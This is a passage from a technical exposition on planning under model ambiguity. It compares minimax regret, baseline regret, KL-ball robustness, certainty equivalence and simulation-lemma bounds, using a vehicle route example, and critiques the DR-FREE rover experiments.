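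The rule is also awkward because an option that the agent would never take can change its choice between two others. Suppose a third route crosses a lake, which freezes in the same weather that ices the road. Its cost is 10 at a slip probability of 0 and falls steadily to 1 at the top of the interval. The short route's largest regret is now 3.56, because in the iciest model the vehicle could have crossed the lake for 1. The long route's is still 3 and the lake's is 9, so the vehicle switches from the short route to the long one. Averaging and the worst-case rule score each route without reference to the others, so adding the lake could not change how they rank the other two.

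### Why regret is hard to compute

For problems with many steps, Rigter and colleagues write regret as a recursion. Each action has a gap, which is the expected cost of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, minus the expected cost of acting optimally from the start. Under one fixed model, the optimal costs cancel from one step to the next, so the regret of a policy is the expected sum of its gaps. They then let nature choose a model at each step to make the total as large as possible, and present this as an exact method for rectangular sets.

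However, a gap depends on the optimal costs of later steps, which depend on the model at other states. Suppose the vehicle can either drive home or go to a junction, both at no cost. From the junction, a paved road costs 10, and a dirt track costs 0 if it is dry and 10 if it is muddy. A policy that goes to the junction and takes the paved road has a regret of 10 in either case. If the track is muddy, the gap is 10 for going to the junction and 0 for taking the paved road, and if it is dry, these values are reversed. Adding the largest gap at each step therefore gives 20, because it combines the gap for a muddy track at the first step with the gap for a dry track at the second. Avoiding this requires using the same model at every step, which removes the simplicity of dynamic programming.

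Later complexity results suggest that no easy repair exists. Engelen and colleagues prove that even checking whether one given policy's regret stays below a limit is coNP-hard for rectangular sets. In ordinary robust planning, rectangularity makes the corresponding check easy. In one of their examples, two policies pass through the same uncertain transition, whose probability is x, and the difference in their values is

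x(1 − x)/(4 − x).

The difference is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54. Over a rectangular set, the worst-case cost is always attained at an extreme point. Here the maximum is at an irrational value between the extremes, because a change in x that hurts one policy also hurts the policy it is compared with.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study finite lists of models and prove that finding the best single policy is also NP-hard in this setting. They consider deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Their algorithm searches over partly specified policies and computes the lowest cost each one could still achieve under each model separately. No way of completing the policy can have a lower cost under any of the models, so the algorithm can discard all the completions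 together when their regret must exceed that of the best policy found so far.

On 13 test problems with a five-minute limit, the algorithm achieved the lowest regret on 11 and came within 0.01 on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine, while an earlier exact method did so on three. Planning for the average model took less than a second but matched the lowest regret on only two problems. On a taxi problem with unreliable passengers, planning for the average model had a regret of 35.4, compared with 12.5 for the new algorithm. Rigter and colleagues' method, which is only approximate for lists like these, matched the lowest regret on six problems.

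Lutz and colleagues also let the agent prepare several policies and choose among them once it knows the true model. A rescue team, for example, might train for two plans and pick one after inspecting the site. Adding a second policy produced the largest improvement and removed all regret on two of the benchmarks. Two prepared routes give the vehicle zero regret if it learns the slip probability before leaving.

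Engelen and colleagues consider a selector that learns during operation instead. In their example, an actuator has an unknown slip level between 0 and 1, and its chance of success falls with the square of the calibration error. The best single calibration has a regret of 1/4, a set of three has 1/16, and a set of five has 1/64. These figures assume the agent uses the best member of the set from the start, so they exclude its losses while it learns which member is best.

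### Regret against a trusted policy

A hospital or a firm usually has a policy already, and its main concern may be that a new one will be worse. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, replace the best policy for each model with this baseline, π_B. For costs, the agent minimises over π

the maximum over models p in the set of { V(π,p) − V(π_B,p) }.

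Keeping the baseline gives zero improvement, so the solution is never worse than the baseline if the true model is in the set.

A simpler test accepts a new policy only if its highest cost over the set is below the baseline's lowest. This test can reject an obvious improvement. Suppose the baseline makes an unnecessary detour that costs 1 and then takes the short route. Dropping the detour lowers the cost by 1 under every model, but the test rejects the change because the new policy's highest cost is 4.56 and the baseline's lowest is 2. Baseline regret compares both policies under the same model, so the uncertainty about slipping cancels. The agent can then improve on the baseline where its model is accurate and follow the baseline elsewhere.

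Petrik and colleagues also show that the agent may have to randomise. In their example, one action improves on the baseline by 1 under the first of two models and by nothing under the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected improvement of 1/2.

This problem is NP-hard even for rectangular sets, unless the agent knows exactly what happens under the baseline's actions. The baseline then performs equally well under every model in the set, and the problem becomes ordinary robust planning. Petrik and colleagues assume this knowledge as an approximation, since the data often come from running the baseline and describe its actions best. In their experiments, the approximation outperformed the standard robust method when the model was uncertain.

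The table compares the rules at radius 0.02. For the two kinds of regret, the figures are the largest regret over the interval.

| Rule | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 4.56 | 4 | long |
| Averaging, uniform prior | 2.78 | 4 | short |
| Smooth ambiguity, θ = 1 | 3.90 | 4 | short |
| Smooth ambiguity, θ = 0.5 | 4.21 | 4 | long |
| KL penalty, α = 77 (no fixed set) | 3.02 | 4 | short |
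| Minimax regret | 0.56 | 3 | short |
| Regret against the long route | 0.56 | 0 | long |
| Regret against the short route | 0 | 3 | short |

### Plans that survive new evidence

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, after learning something it had planned for, it still wants to do what it planned. An agent that minimises average cost and updates its prior by Bayes' rule has this property, but one that follows the worst-case rule may not.

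Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. The agent wins a prize if it is yellow, and otherwise must bet on red or black for the same prize. Before the draw, the agent plans to bet on black, because that amounts to betting on "black or yellow" rather than on "red or yellow".

The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule to each model in its set. If the urn holds b black balls, the chance of red is 30/(30 + b), which lies between 1/3 and 1. The chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. The agent now prefers red and abandons its plan, because the bet on black looked safe only while yellow could make up for any shortage of black balls.

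A rectangular set prevents this because it contains every combination of a probability for the first piece of news and a probability for what follows. The agent can then find the worst case of a whole plan by working backwards, as in the robust Bellman equation, so the choice that looks best later is also the one in the plan. In the urn example, the chance of yellow can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red among the other balls can independently be anything from 1/3 to 1. With this set, the plan to bet on black has a worst case of 0, so the agent plans to bet on red and does so.

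But this set includes an urn with 90 red balls, although the agent knows there are only 30. The agent becomes consistent by allowing for a model it knows is false, and it loses the preference for known odds that Ellsberg described. The result also depends on the order of the news, because the agent would need a different rectangular set if it first learned whether the ball is red.

The agent could instead keep its original set and commit to the first plan. It would then bet on black partly because of a prize it would have won if the ball had been yellow, even though it now knows the ball is not yellow. Opinions differ on whether that is reasonable. A fixed KL penalty avoids the problem when costs are undiscounted, because the chain rule divides the penalty among the steps. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) develops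 preferences for recursive problems that combine dislike of ambiguity among models with the worry that the models are wrong.

An agent can be consistent and still learn little. Suppose the vehicle's set contains every fixed slip probability from 0 to 0.036, and the vehicle applies Bayes' rule to each model separately. After 1,000 trips without a slip, the model with a probability of 0.036 still gives 0.036 for the next trip, so the worst case is unchanged. To learn, the vehicle must also discard models that fit the record badly. If it discards every model under which the record is less than a twentieth as likely as under the best model, 99 trips without a slip rule out every probability of 0.03 or more, and the vehicle can take the short route. But a vehicle that follows the worst-case rule starts on the long route, where it gathers no evidence about slips, so those 99 trips would have to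 come from someone else's record.

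## When an agent that ignores ambiguity fails

The ambiguity-unaware vehicle takes the short route from its first trip, so it gathers evidence about slips but also suffers their consequences, which can be serious. Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, report that a robust agent completed a task with real rovers that agents relying on a model learned from biased data could not. They also show that no agent facing ambiguity can outperform one that knows its environment perfectly. An ambiguity-unaware agent with a correct nominal model acts the same way as that ideal agent. It does worse only when an error in its model leads it to a worse action.

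### Errors that change the decision

If the true slip probability is 0.025, the vehicle's nominal figure is too low by a factor of 2.5 and its cost forecast is too low by 1.5, but the error does no harm because the short route is still the better one. The error is also harmless if the true probability is below 0.01. At 0.05, however, the vehicle takes the short route at an expected cost of 6, when the other route's cost is 4.

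A designer can calculate how far the truth must lie from the nominal model p0 before another plan becomes as good as the chosen one. Let d be the cost of the chosen plan minus the cost of the alternative, so that d has a negative mean under p0. The formula of Donsker and Varadhan, with f = βd, gives

D(p||p0) ≥ β E_p[d] − log E0[exp(βd)].

If the alternative is at least as good under p, then E_p[d] ≥ 0, and the divergence is at least −log E0[exp(βd)] for every β > 0. The largest of these lower bounds is the smallest divergence that can reverse the ranking. For the two routes, d is −3 without a slip and 97 with one. The bound is largest when β is about 0.011, where it equals 0.0132 nats, the radius at which the robust vehicle changes its route.

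When the divergence is small and the cost difference d is not too skewed, the result is roughly the squared nominal advantage divided by twice the variance of d. A decision is therefore fragile when one plan's average advantage is small compared with the random variation in d.

Rare, costly outcomes produce this situation. In the table below, the cost of a slip varies, but the short route's nominal expected cost stays at 2. The last column is based on two assumptions. The true slip probability is five times the nominal one, which makes the true expected cost 6 in every row, and the vehicle relies on the slip frequency in its own record of 100 trips.

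| Cost of a slip | Nominal probability | Probability at which the routes tie | Divergence at the tie (nats) | Chance of wrongly taking the short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.154 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0132 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0013 | 61% |

In the middle row, the vehicle makes the mistake when its record contains two slips or fewer. In the last row, it does so when the record contains no slips, which happens 61 per cent of the time. It would need 1,000 trips to bring that figure down to about 12 per cent.

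### The optimizer's curse

Estimation error does more harm when the agent has many plans to choose from. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the option with the best estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose several plans have the same true cost, and the agent estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error. With three plans, the lowest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true cost. The gap grows to about 1.5 with ten plans and about 3.2 with 1,000.

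The disappointment shrinks as the true costs move apart, because luck then has less influence on which plan looks best. For three options, Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports an expected disappointment of 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation, and the agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. When they differ by three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98 per cent of the time. Because of a simulation error, the original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 for a difference of one standard deviation.

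An agent can be disappointed without any loss. If all the plans are equally good, its forecast is too optimistic, but it loses nothing by its choice. With three plans, the average loss from choosing wrongly is about 0.3 when the spacing is one and about 0.05 when it is three.

Ignoring ambiguity does more harm when the agent knows some plans much better than others. Suppose it knows that its usual plan has a loss of 4, and it has nine untried plans that each have a true loss of 5. If its estimates for the untried plans have a standard error of 1, at least one estimate falls below 4 about 79 per cent of the time, and the agent switches to a worse plan. With only one untried plan, it would switch 16 per cent of the time.

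A robust agent adds a margin to each uncertain estimate. If the margin is 1.645 standard errors, the chance of switching to one of the nine untried plans falls to about 4 per cent. But if the estimates for all ten plans have equally large errors, they all get the same margin, so the robust agent makes a more cautious forecast but picks the same plan as the agent that ignores ambiguity.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards what the agent expected beforehand. If untried plans usually cost about 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, an estimate of 3.5 with a standard error of 1 becomes 4.7, and the agent keeps its usual plan. This requires a prior, which is harder to justify if the agent has not tried many similar plans before.

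In a Markov decision process, the planner chooses among whole policies, and ten states with two actions each allow 1,024 deterministic ones. The performance estimates all depend on one model, so their errors are not independent, but the planner still favours policies that look better than they are because of the model's mistakes. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes choosing from a smaller class of policies, or adding noise to them, to stop the planner from tailoring a policy so closely to the learned model. Its bound on the loss has one term that falls as the class grows to include better policies, and another that rises as the class takes in policies whose performance differs more between the learned and true models.

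This gets worse when the data cover only part of the environment. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent trained on a fixed dataset may choose actions that rarely appear in it, where the model has to extrapolate. For instance, if a vehicle has records only from main roads, its model may predict an excellent shortcut through a district that the records don't cover. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a corresponding error bound with two terms, one for the model's error on the recorded data and one for how far the new policy departs from the policy that produced the data.

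### A bound on the loss

The most that an error in the model can cost follows from a short calculation. For a single decision, write V(a,p) for the expected cost of plan a under model p. Let a be the plan that is best under p0 and b the plan that is best under the true model p. The loss is

V(a,p) − V(b,p) = [V(a,p) − V(a,p0)] + [V(a,p0) − V(b,p0)] + [V(b,p0) − V(b,p)].

The first and third brackets are each the error in the forecast cost of one plan, so if no forecast is wrong by more than ε, each is at most ε. The middle bracket is −g, where g is the nominal advantage of a over b. The loss is therefore at most 2ε − g, and if g is greater than 2ε the agent cannot have chosen wrongly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent that compares candidate actions by simulating them. That agent's loss is at most 2ε, and it chooses correctly whenever the true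 gap between the best and second-best candidates exceeds 2ε.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound in terms of KL divergence. If costs lie within a range of width C, then ε is at most C√(D(p||p0)/2), and

loss ≤ C√(2D(p||p0)) − g.

A slip probability of 0.05 has a divergence of 0.041 from the nominal model, so with C = 100 and g = 2 the bound is about 27, while the actual loss is 2. The bound is loose because Pinsker's inequality overstates the change for rare events and because the bound allows for an error in the long route's cost, even though that cost is certain. With the actual forecast errors of 4 and 0, the same calculation gives the exact loss, 4 + 0 − 2 = 2.

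Over many steps, an error in the model affects both where the agent goes next and everything that follows. Suppose each step's cost depends on the state and action and lies between 0 and C, and the true transition probabilities have a KL divergence of at most ρ from the nominal ones at every state and action. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance between them at each step to δ = √(ρ/2). Let e be the largest difference, over all starting states, between a fixed policy's total discounted costs under the two models.

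The cost of the first step is the same under both models. The models then disagree about where at most a share δ of the probability goes, and future costs differ between states by at most C/(1 − γ), so this disagreement contributes at most γδC/(1 − γ). The future costs themselves differ between the models by at most e, which contributes at most γe. Therefore

e ≤ γδC/(1 − γ) + γe, which gives e ≤ γδC/(1 − γ)².

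This is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration. By the argument for a single decision, the loss from planning with the wrong model is at most twice as large, or

γC√(2ρ)/(1 − γ)².

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), appears squared because a longer horizon gives the agent more steps at which to go wrong and gives each mistake more later steps to affect. Problems with a fixed number of steps show the same pattern. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) shows that the error over H steps is at most H(H − 1)/2 times the one-step error, which is 1,225 times the one-step error when H is 50.

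Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that this argument allows the models to disagree about a further share δ of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. They track the share on which the models still agree instead. That share is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps and never becomes negative. The resulting limit on the forecast error is

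γδC / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ) ).

The table compares the two limits for C = 1 and δ = 0.02, the total variation distance between slip probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03.

| Discount factor | Highest possible total cost | Classic limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 66 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19,980 | 952 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the classic limit is nearly twice the highest possible cost, so it gives no information. The tighter limit is informative but still large. An error of two percentage points in each step's probabilities can produce a forecast error two-thirds as large as the highest possible cost. The 50 trips in the earlier example show the same effect on a small scale.

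### Irreversible steps

Lobel and Parr prove that no general bound can be smaller than theirs by constructing a case that reaches it. The case has a good state and a bad state. Under one model, the agent always stays in the state where it starts. Under the other, it moves from the good state to the bad one with probability δ per step and then stays there.

For example, the good state could be a working machine, which costs nothing, and the bad state a broken one, which costs 1 per step. In the nominal model, the machine works forever. In reality, it breaks with probability 0.02 per step and no one can repair it. With γ = 0.99, the expected total discounted cost is 66, instead of the 0 predicted by the nominal model.

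Suppose the owner can buy maintenance for 0.1 per step, a total of 10, that prevents every breakdown. An owner who trusts the nominal model declines it and loses 56. If a broken machine instead had a 50 per cent chance of repair at each step, going without maintenance would cost only about 3.8 in total, so declining it would be right. The same error in the breakdown probability does great harm only when the breakdown is permanent.

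The size of the bound also suggests a remedy that needs no ambiguity set, which is to plan with a smaller discount factor than the one that describes the agent's actual aims. The agent then neglects some distant costs but relies less on distant predictions. *POMRL* (2022) builds on 2015 work by Jiang and colleagues, which defines the best planning horizon as the one that minimises the loss under an inaccurate model. That horizon can be shorter than the true one. The remedy suits errors that accumulate gradually, but it could make an irreversible loss more likely, because a short-sighted owner has even less reason to pay for maintenance.

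### When trusting the model works

An agent loses nothing by ignoring ambiguity if the same action is best under every plausible model. If the long route cost 6 instead of 4, the short route would be at least as good at every slip probability up to 0.05. The robust vehicle would then also take the short route at any radius below 0.041.

Feedback can also keep errors from accumulating. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) considers dynamics that multiply the distance between two states by at most K at each step. If the one-step prediction error is at most Δ in Wasserstein distance, the error after n steps is at most

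Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

With K = 0.5, this never exceeds 2Δ. With K = 1, it grows in proportion to n, and with K = 1.1, it exceeds 1,100Δ after 50 steps. A thermostat with a slightly wrong model of a room does little harm, because the room's temperature tends to settle and each new reading corrects the forecast.

An agent that repeats a decision can correct its model from the outcomes. Suppose the true slip probability is 0.05 and the vehicle starts with its record of one slip in 100 trips. If it updates its estimate after each trip, it needs roughly 100 more trips before the estimate passes 0.03 and it changes route. The delay adds a total cost of about 200. A firm that makes thousands of trips may accept that, but learning from outcomes doesn't help if the first slip destroys the vehicle.

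The most precise results in favour of trusting the model concern linear systems with quadratic costs. Control engineers call it *certainty equivalence* when a designer fits a model and then treats it as the truth. (The term also has another meaning, in which the designer replaces random quantities by their expected values. *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (2024) notes that this second kind is optimal for linear-quadratic problems but not in general, and gives a bound that supports the engineering view that it works well when the noise is small.)

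Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analyse a controller that knows the costs but has only estimates of the matrices A and B. If neither estimate is wrong by more than ε, and ε is small enough, the controller's extra cost is proportional to ε². A robust controller by Dean and colleagues had a guarantee proportional to ε. The proof has three steps:

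1. An error of size ε in A and B changes the solution of the Riccati equation, which gives the cost of starting in each state, by an amount proportional to ε.
2. The controller's gain depends smoothly on that solution, so the error in the gain is also proportional to ε.
3. The best gain is at the bottom of a smooth curve, where the slope is zero, so the extra cost is proportional to the square of the error in the gain.

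In the route choice, the better action changes abruptly when the slip probability passes 0.03, so there is no such smooth curve. From there, the loss grows in direct proportion to the error.

A one-dimensional system shows both the advantage and the danger of ignoring ambiguity. Let x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t, where the noise w_t has variance 1 and the cost per step is x_t² + u_t². The nominal model has a = 1, for which the best gain is 0.62. The table shows the long-run average cost of this gain and of a more cautious gain of 0.9 for different true values of a.

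| True a | Lowest possible cost | Cost with the nominal gain | Cost with a gain of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| 1.1 | 1.77 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| 1.2 | 1.95 | 2.09 | 1.99 |
| 1.5 | 2.63 | 6.22 | 2.83 |
| 1.6 | 2.90 | 38.7 | 3.55 |
| 1.7 | 3.20 | infinite | 5.03 |

With an error of 0.1, the nominal gain's cost is lower than the cautious gain's and only 0.03 above the best possible controller's. With an error of 0.2, the cautious gain is better. Above a = 1.618, the nominal gain no longer stabilises the system and its cost is infinite.

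Mania and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general. Guaranteeing stability requires a much smaller estimation error for the certainty-equivalent controller than for the robust one, and they conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate. With plenty of data, certainty equivalence has the better guarantee. The estimation error typically falls as 1/√N with N samples, so 100 times as much data reduces the bound on the certainty-equivalent controller's suboptimality by a factor of 100, compared with 10 for the robust controller.

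They also prove a quadratic bound for controllers that receive only noisy observations. The bound applies only when the error is below a limit that depends on the system. That limit can be tiny for systems like the one in Doyle's example, where an actuator error of just over 1 per cent makes such a controller unstable, so the example doesn't contradict the bound.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, later simplified the bound for fully observed systems. With suitably scaled noise and costs, and estimates close enough to the truth, the extra cost is at most

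142‖P‖⁸ × (squared error in A + squared error in B),

where P is the Riccati solution for the true system. Mania and colleagues' most explicit bound requires that the controller be able to steer the system from any state to any other. Simchowitz and Foster require only that some controller can stabilise it. The constant is very cautious. For the one-dimensional system with a true value of 1.05, the formula gives about 24, while the actual extra cost is 0.006. The result is useful for how the loss shrinks as the model improves, and much less so for its size.

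Simchowitz and Foster also study a controller that learns while it operates. If it follows its current model and adds random noise to its actions, its total cost over T steps exceeds that of the best linear controller by an amount that grows as √T. They prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate, so a more elaborate treatment of uncertainty would not improve it. The noise is essential because some other systems behave exactly like the nominal model under the gain that is best for that model. A controller that always applied this gain could never discover which system it was controlling.

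### When the robust agent fails too

With a ball of radius 0.01, the robust vehicle takes the short route, where its expected loss is at most 3.70 for any slip probability in the ball. If the true slip probability is 0.05, which lies outside the ball, its expected loss is 6, the same as the unaware vehicle's.

The guarantee weakens gradually outside the set. For a single decision, if the true model is within a total variation distance δ of some model in the set, the expected cost exceeds the guaranteed value by at most Cδ. Here δ is 0.023 and C is 100, so Cδ is 2.3, the whole difference between 3.70 and 6. Over many steps the simulation lemma applies again, so even a small distance between the true model and the set can greatly increase the expected cost.

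Robustness does not help with the broken machine either. Every model in a KL ball gives zero probability to a breakdown that the nominal model rules out, so the robust owner also declines the maintenance.

A robust agent can even do worse than an unaware one if it avoids an uncertainty it has modelled and takes on one it has not. At a radius of 0.02, the vehicle takes the long route because that route's cost in the model is always 4. Suppose the long route crosses a bridge that is closed on one trip in 100, which adds 1,000 to the cost of that trip, and the model leaves this out. The long route then has an average cost of 14. If the slip probability is 0.01, the unaware vehicle's average cost is 2.

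A wrong cost function causes a different problem, because the ball varies only the probabilities. If a slip really costs 500 instead of 100, the short route has an expected cost of 6 at the nominal slip probability. A robust vehicle with a radius of 0.01 still takes that route. A larger radius would make it choose the long route, but only because the cost function already counts slips as harmful.

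If the cost function omits a harm, the worst-case model gives that harm no extra weight. Suppose trips on the short route sometimes damage a fence, which the cost function omits. The worst-case model makes slips more likely and every trip without a slip less likely, including those that damage the fence. The vehicle then takes more care to avoid slipping but not to protect the fence.

Some robust methods also allow for errors in the costs. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) places a range around each reward as well as a set around the transition probabilities. When the ranges for different states and actions are independent, the worst case for costs is the top of each range. If a slip could cost up to 400, the short route would have an expected cost of up to 5 at the nominal slip probability, and the vehicle would take the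 long route. Adding the same margin to the cost of every action at every step of a discounted problem would not change any decision.

In the simulation lemma, an error of up to ε in each step's cost changes the total by at most ε/(1 − γ), whereas the bound for transition errors has 1/(1 − γ) squared. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in each step's cost adds at most 1 to the total, while a total variation error of 0.01 in the transitions can add about 50 when costs lie between 0 and 1. Small errors in the costs are therefore less serious than small errors in the transitions. But if the cost function leaves out a harm, ε is as large as the harm itself, and the designer can set a range around the harm's cost only after noticing the omission.

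## Experiments with robots and simulators

In Shafiei and colleagues' rover trials, the cost function did include the harm, because it penalised positions near obstacles, but the model of how the rover moves was wrong. Their method, DR-FREE ("distributionally robust free energy"), combines KL balls with the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience proposed by co-author Karl Friston, which explains adaptive behaviour as the minimisation of a quantity called free energy.

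### Free energy and the robust policy

The free energy of a policy has two parts:

F = D(P||Q) + E_P[ total cost ].

P is the distribution over whole trajectories of states and actions that the policy and the environment produce. Q, the *generative model*, is a reference distribution that the designer chooses, and it need not predict anything despite its name. In the main rover trials, Q puts the next position at the goal whatever the rover does, so D(P||Q) penalizes distance from the goal. The ambiguity set surrounds a separate nominal model, p0, which the agent learns from data.

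DR-FREE places a KL ball around p0 for each state and action, with a radius ρ that can vary between them, and solves

minimise over policies: the maximum, over models p in the balls, of F.

These sets are rectangular, so the agent can work backwards one step at a time. For one state and action, let q be the reference distribution for the next state x', and let c(x') be the cost of that state plus the lowest free energy achievable from there on. Nature then maximises

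D(p||q) + E_p[c].

An expected cost alone would be linear in p, but D(p||q) is convex in p, and maximising a convex function is hard in general. A rearrangement removes the difficulty. Since log(p/q) is the sum of log(p/p0) and log(p0/q), nature's objective equals

D(p||p0) + E_p[L], where L(x') = log( p0(x')/q(x') ) + c(x').

The first term is at most ρ for every model in the ball. The second is an ordinary expected cost with L in place of c, so the duality formula gives its highest value:

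c̃ = minimum over α > 0 of { α log E0[exp(L/α)] + αρ }.

Nature's objective is therefore at most ρ + c̃. Shafiei and colleagues call this sum the cost of ambiguity and write η for the radius.

The agent now chooses a probability π(u) for each action u. Let r(u) be the reference probability of that action and A(u) its own cost plus ρ + c̃. The agent minimises

D(π||r) + Σ π(u) A(u).

By the formula of Donsker and Varadhan with f = −A, this is never below −log Σ r(u) exp(−A(u)), and it reaches that value when

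π(u) is proportional to r(u) exp(−A(u)).

This is a *softmax* policy. It gives every action some probability, but less to actions with a high cost or a high ambiguity cost.

Suppose the vehicle has no prior preference between its two routes, and q is the same as p0. At radius zero, A is 2 for the short route and 4 for the long one, so the vehicle takes the short route on 88 per cent of trips. At radius 0.1, the short route's A rises to 9.15, and the vehicle takes it on only 0.6 per cent of trips. The scale of the costs also affects the choice, because free energy adds them to a divergence in nats. Doubling all costs would raise the short route's share at radius zero from 88 to 98 per cent.

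The theorem that ambiguity can never improve an agent's performance holds because the nominal model belongs to the ball, so the maximum free energy over the ball is at least the nominal free energy. The theorem compares two free energies that the agent computes, not how two agents would perform in an environment that differs from p0, where the robust agent may do better.

### When the cost of ambiguity is exact

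The sum ρ + c̃ equals nature's maximum only if some model has both a divergence of exactly ρ and the highest possible expected value of L. The published proof assumes the maximum occurs where the divergence equals the radius ρ. This is correct for a continuous next state, such as a rover's position, if L is bounded, because nature can always raise the divergence to ρ by concentrating the distribution on a smaller region.

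With finitely many outcomes, the worst-case model's divergence can be smaller than the radius, and the formula then overstates the free energy. On the short route at radius 0.1, the worst-case model has a slip probability of 0.0805 and a divergence of exactly 0.1, so the formula is exact. At radius 6, the worst-case model makes a slip certain, but its divergence is only 4.6. The maximum free energy is therefore 101 + 4.6 = 105.6, while the formula gives 107. If the long route has only one possible outcome, its ball contains only p0, and the formula overstates its free energy by ρ at every positive radius.

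An overstatement cancels in the softmax only if it is the same for every action. If it varies between actions, it penalises an action for a radius that nature cannot use.

In the exact case, c̃ levels off at the largest value of L as the radius grows, but ρ keeps growing. Nature gains this extra amount by making the next state more predictable, since a narrow distribution has a high divergence from p0. A larger radius therefore raises an action's free energy even when the cost cannot increase.

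In timed runs on the real rovers, Shafiei and colleagues estimated the expectation in c̃ from 50 sampled positions, which adds another source of error. For any radius above log 50 (about 3.9 nats), the minimum over α is then the largest sampled value of L. The samples can miss worse positions, so the computed cost can fall below the true worst-case cost.

### The rover trials

The trials took place on the Robotarium, a platform that researchers can use remotely, with small wheeled robots and a simulator. A rover about 11 cm wide had to cross a 3 m by 2 m arena to a goal without hitting obstacles. At each step it observed its position and chose one of 25 velocities, planning only one step ahead.

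The researchers deliberately made the nominal model wrong. They recorded the rover's response to random commands, but added a tenth of its current position to each recorded next position. They fitted a Gaussian process to these data, a method that learns a smooth function and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. At 1 m from the centre of the arena, the bias is 10 cm per step, whereas the fastest command moves the rover less than 2 cm along each axis in one step.

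The robust agent reached the goal without a collision in every run, at each stage of the model's training, and also succeeded with other layouts of goals and obstacles. The ambiguity-unaware agent used a policy from earlier work by Garrabe, Jesawada, Del Vecchio and Russo, which DR-FREE reproduces when the radius is zero. The ambiguity-unaware agent crashed unless the shortest path was clear, and planning 3, 5, 10 or 50 steps ahead did not help.

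In a control test, the researchers gave the agent the correct model of the rover's motion, and it completed the task at every radius they tried, including zero. This is the paper's best evidence that the biased model caused the crashes.

The published settings, however, make the control harder to interpret. Shafiei and colleagues explain that the unaware agent ignored the obstacles because D(p0||q) was much larger than the expected cost. The reference distribution is a Gaussian around the goal with a standard deviation of 1 cm, so a rover 1 m from the goal lowers the divergence by about 100 when it moves a centimetre closer. The cost function represents obstacles as six bumps, and moving a centimetre towards one adds at most about 5 to the cost. These figures barely differ between the biased and the correct model, so by this arithmetic the unaware agent should have hit obstacles with either.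 Shafiei and colleagues attribute its success to the correct model, but that does not explain how the obstacle cost came to matter.

There is less evidence from physical rovers than from the simulator. The reported timings cover one run for each method. DR-FREE reached the goal in 763 steps, and the unaware agent hit an obstacle after 556. DR-FREE took an average of 0.22 seconds to choose an action, compared with 0.04 seconds for the unaware agent. Much of DR-FREE's extra computation is the search for α, which it repeats for every action at every step. Kim and Sreenath's trained network is one way to avoid that search.

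### A radius that points to the goal

In most of the methods described so far, the radius reflects how wrong the model might be. In the rover trials it is

ρ = D(q||p0), with a maximum of 100 nats,

where q is the distribution centred on the goal. The radius is therefore small when the model predicts that the rover will land near the goal and large when it predicts a position far away. Shafiei and colleagues describe this as greater confidence near the goal, but nothing about the goal made the model more accurate there. They checked afterwards that the true dynamics always lay inside the ball. A designer who did not know the true dynamics could not do this.

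This choice explains the test in which more caution led to a crash. The researchers increased the radius by 50 per cent, and the rover drove into an obstacle near the middle of the arena. With a large radius, ρ dominates the softmax, so the rover tends to take the action with the smallest ρ, which leads most directly to the goal. The obstacle affects only c̃, which has little effect on the softmax at that radius.

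The test also removed the 100-nat limit, which may have mattered more than the extra 50 per cent. When every available action has a radius of 100, ρ cancels in the softmax and the choice depends on c̃ alone. Without the limit, the actions have different radii again. If the nominal model had the same spread as the real noise, the limit would apply everywhere more than about 0.44 m from the goal, which is most of the arena.

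Shafiei and colleagues interpret the crash as a trade of physical risk for epistemic risk, meaning that the rover accepted a collision to avoid uncertainty about its model. But the radius in this experiment did not measure model error, and the "well-understood" direction was just the direction of the goal. If the radius did measure model error, such a trade would be a real danger. A vehicle with a detailed model of a cliff road and only a vague model of a safe road might take the cliff road.

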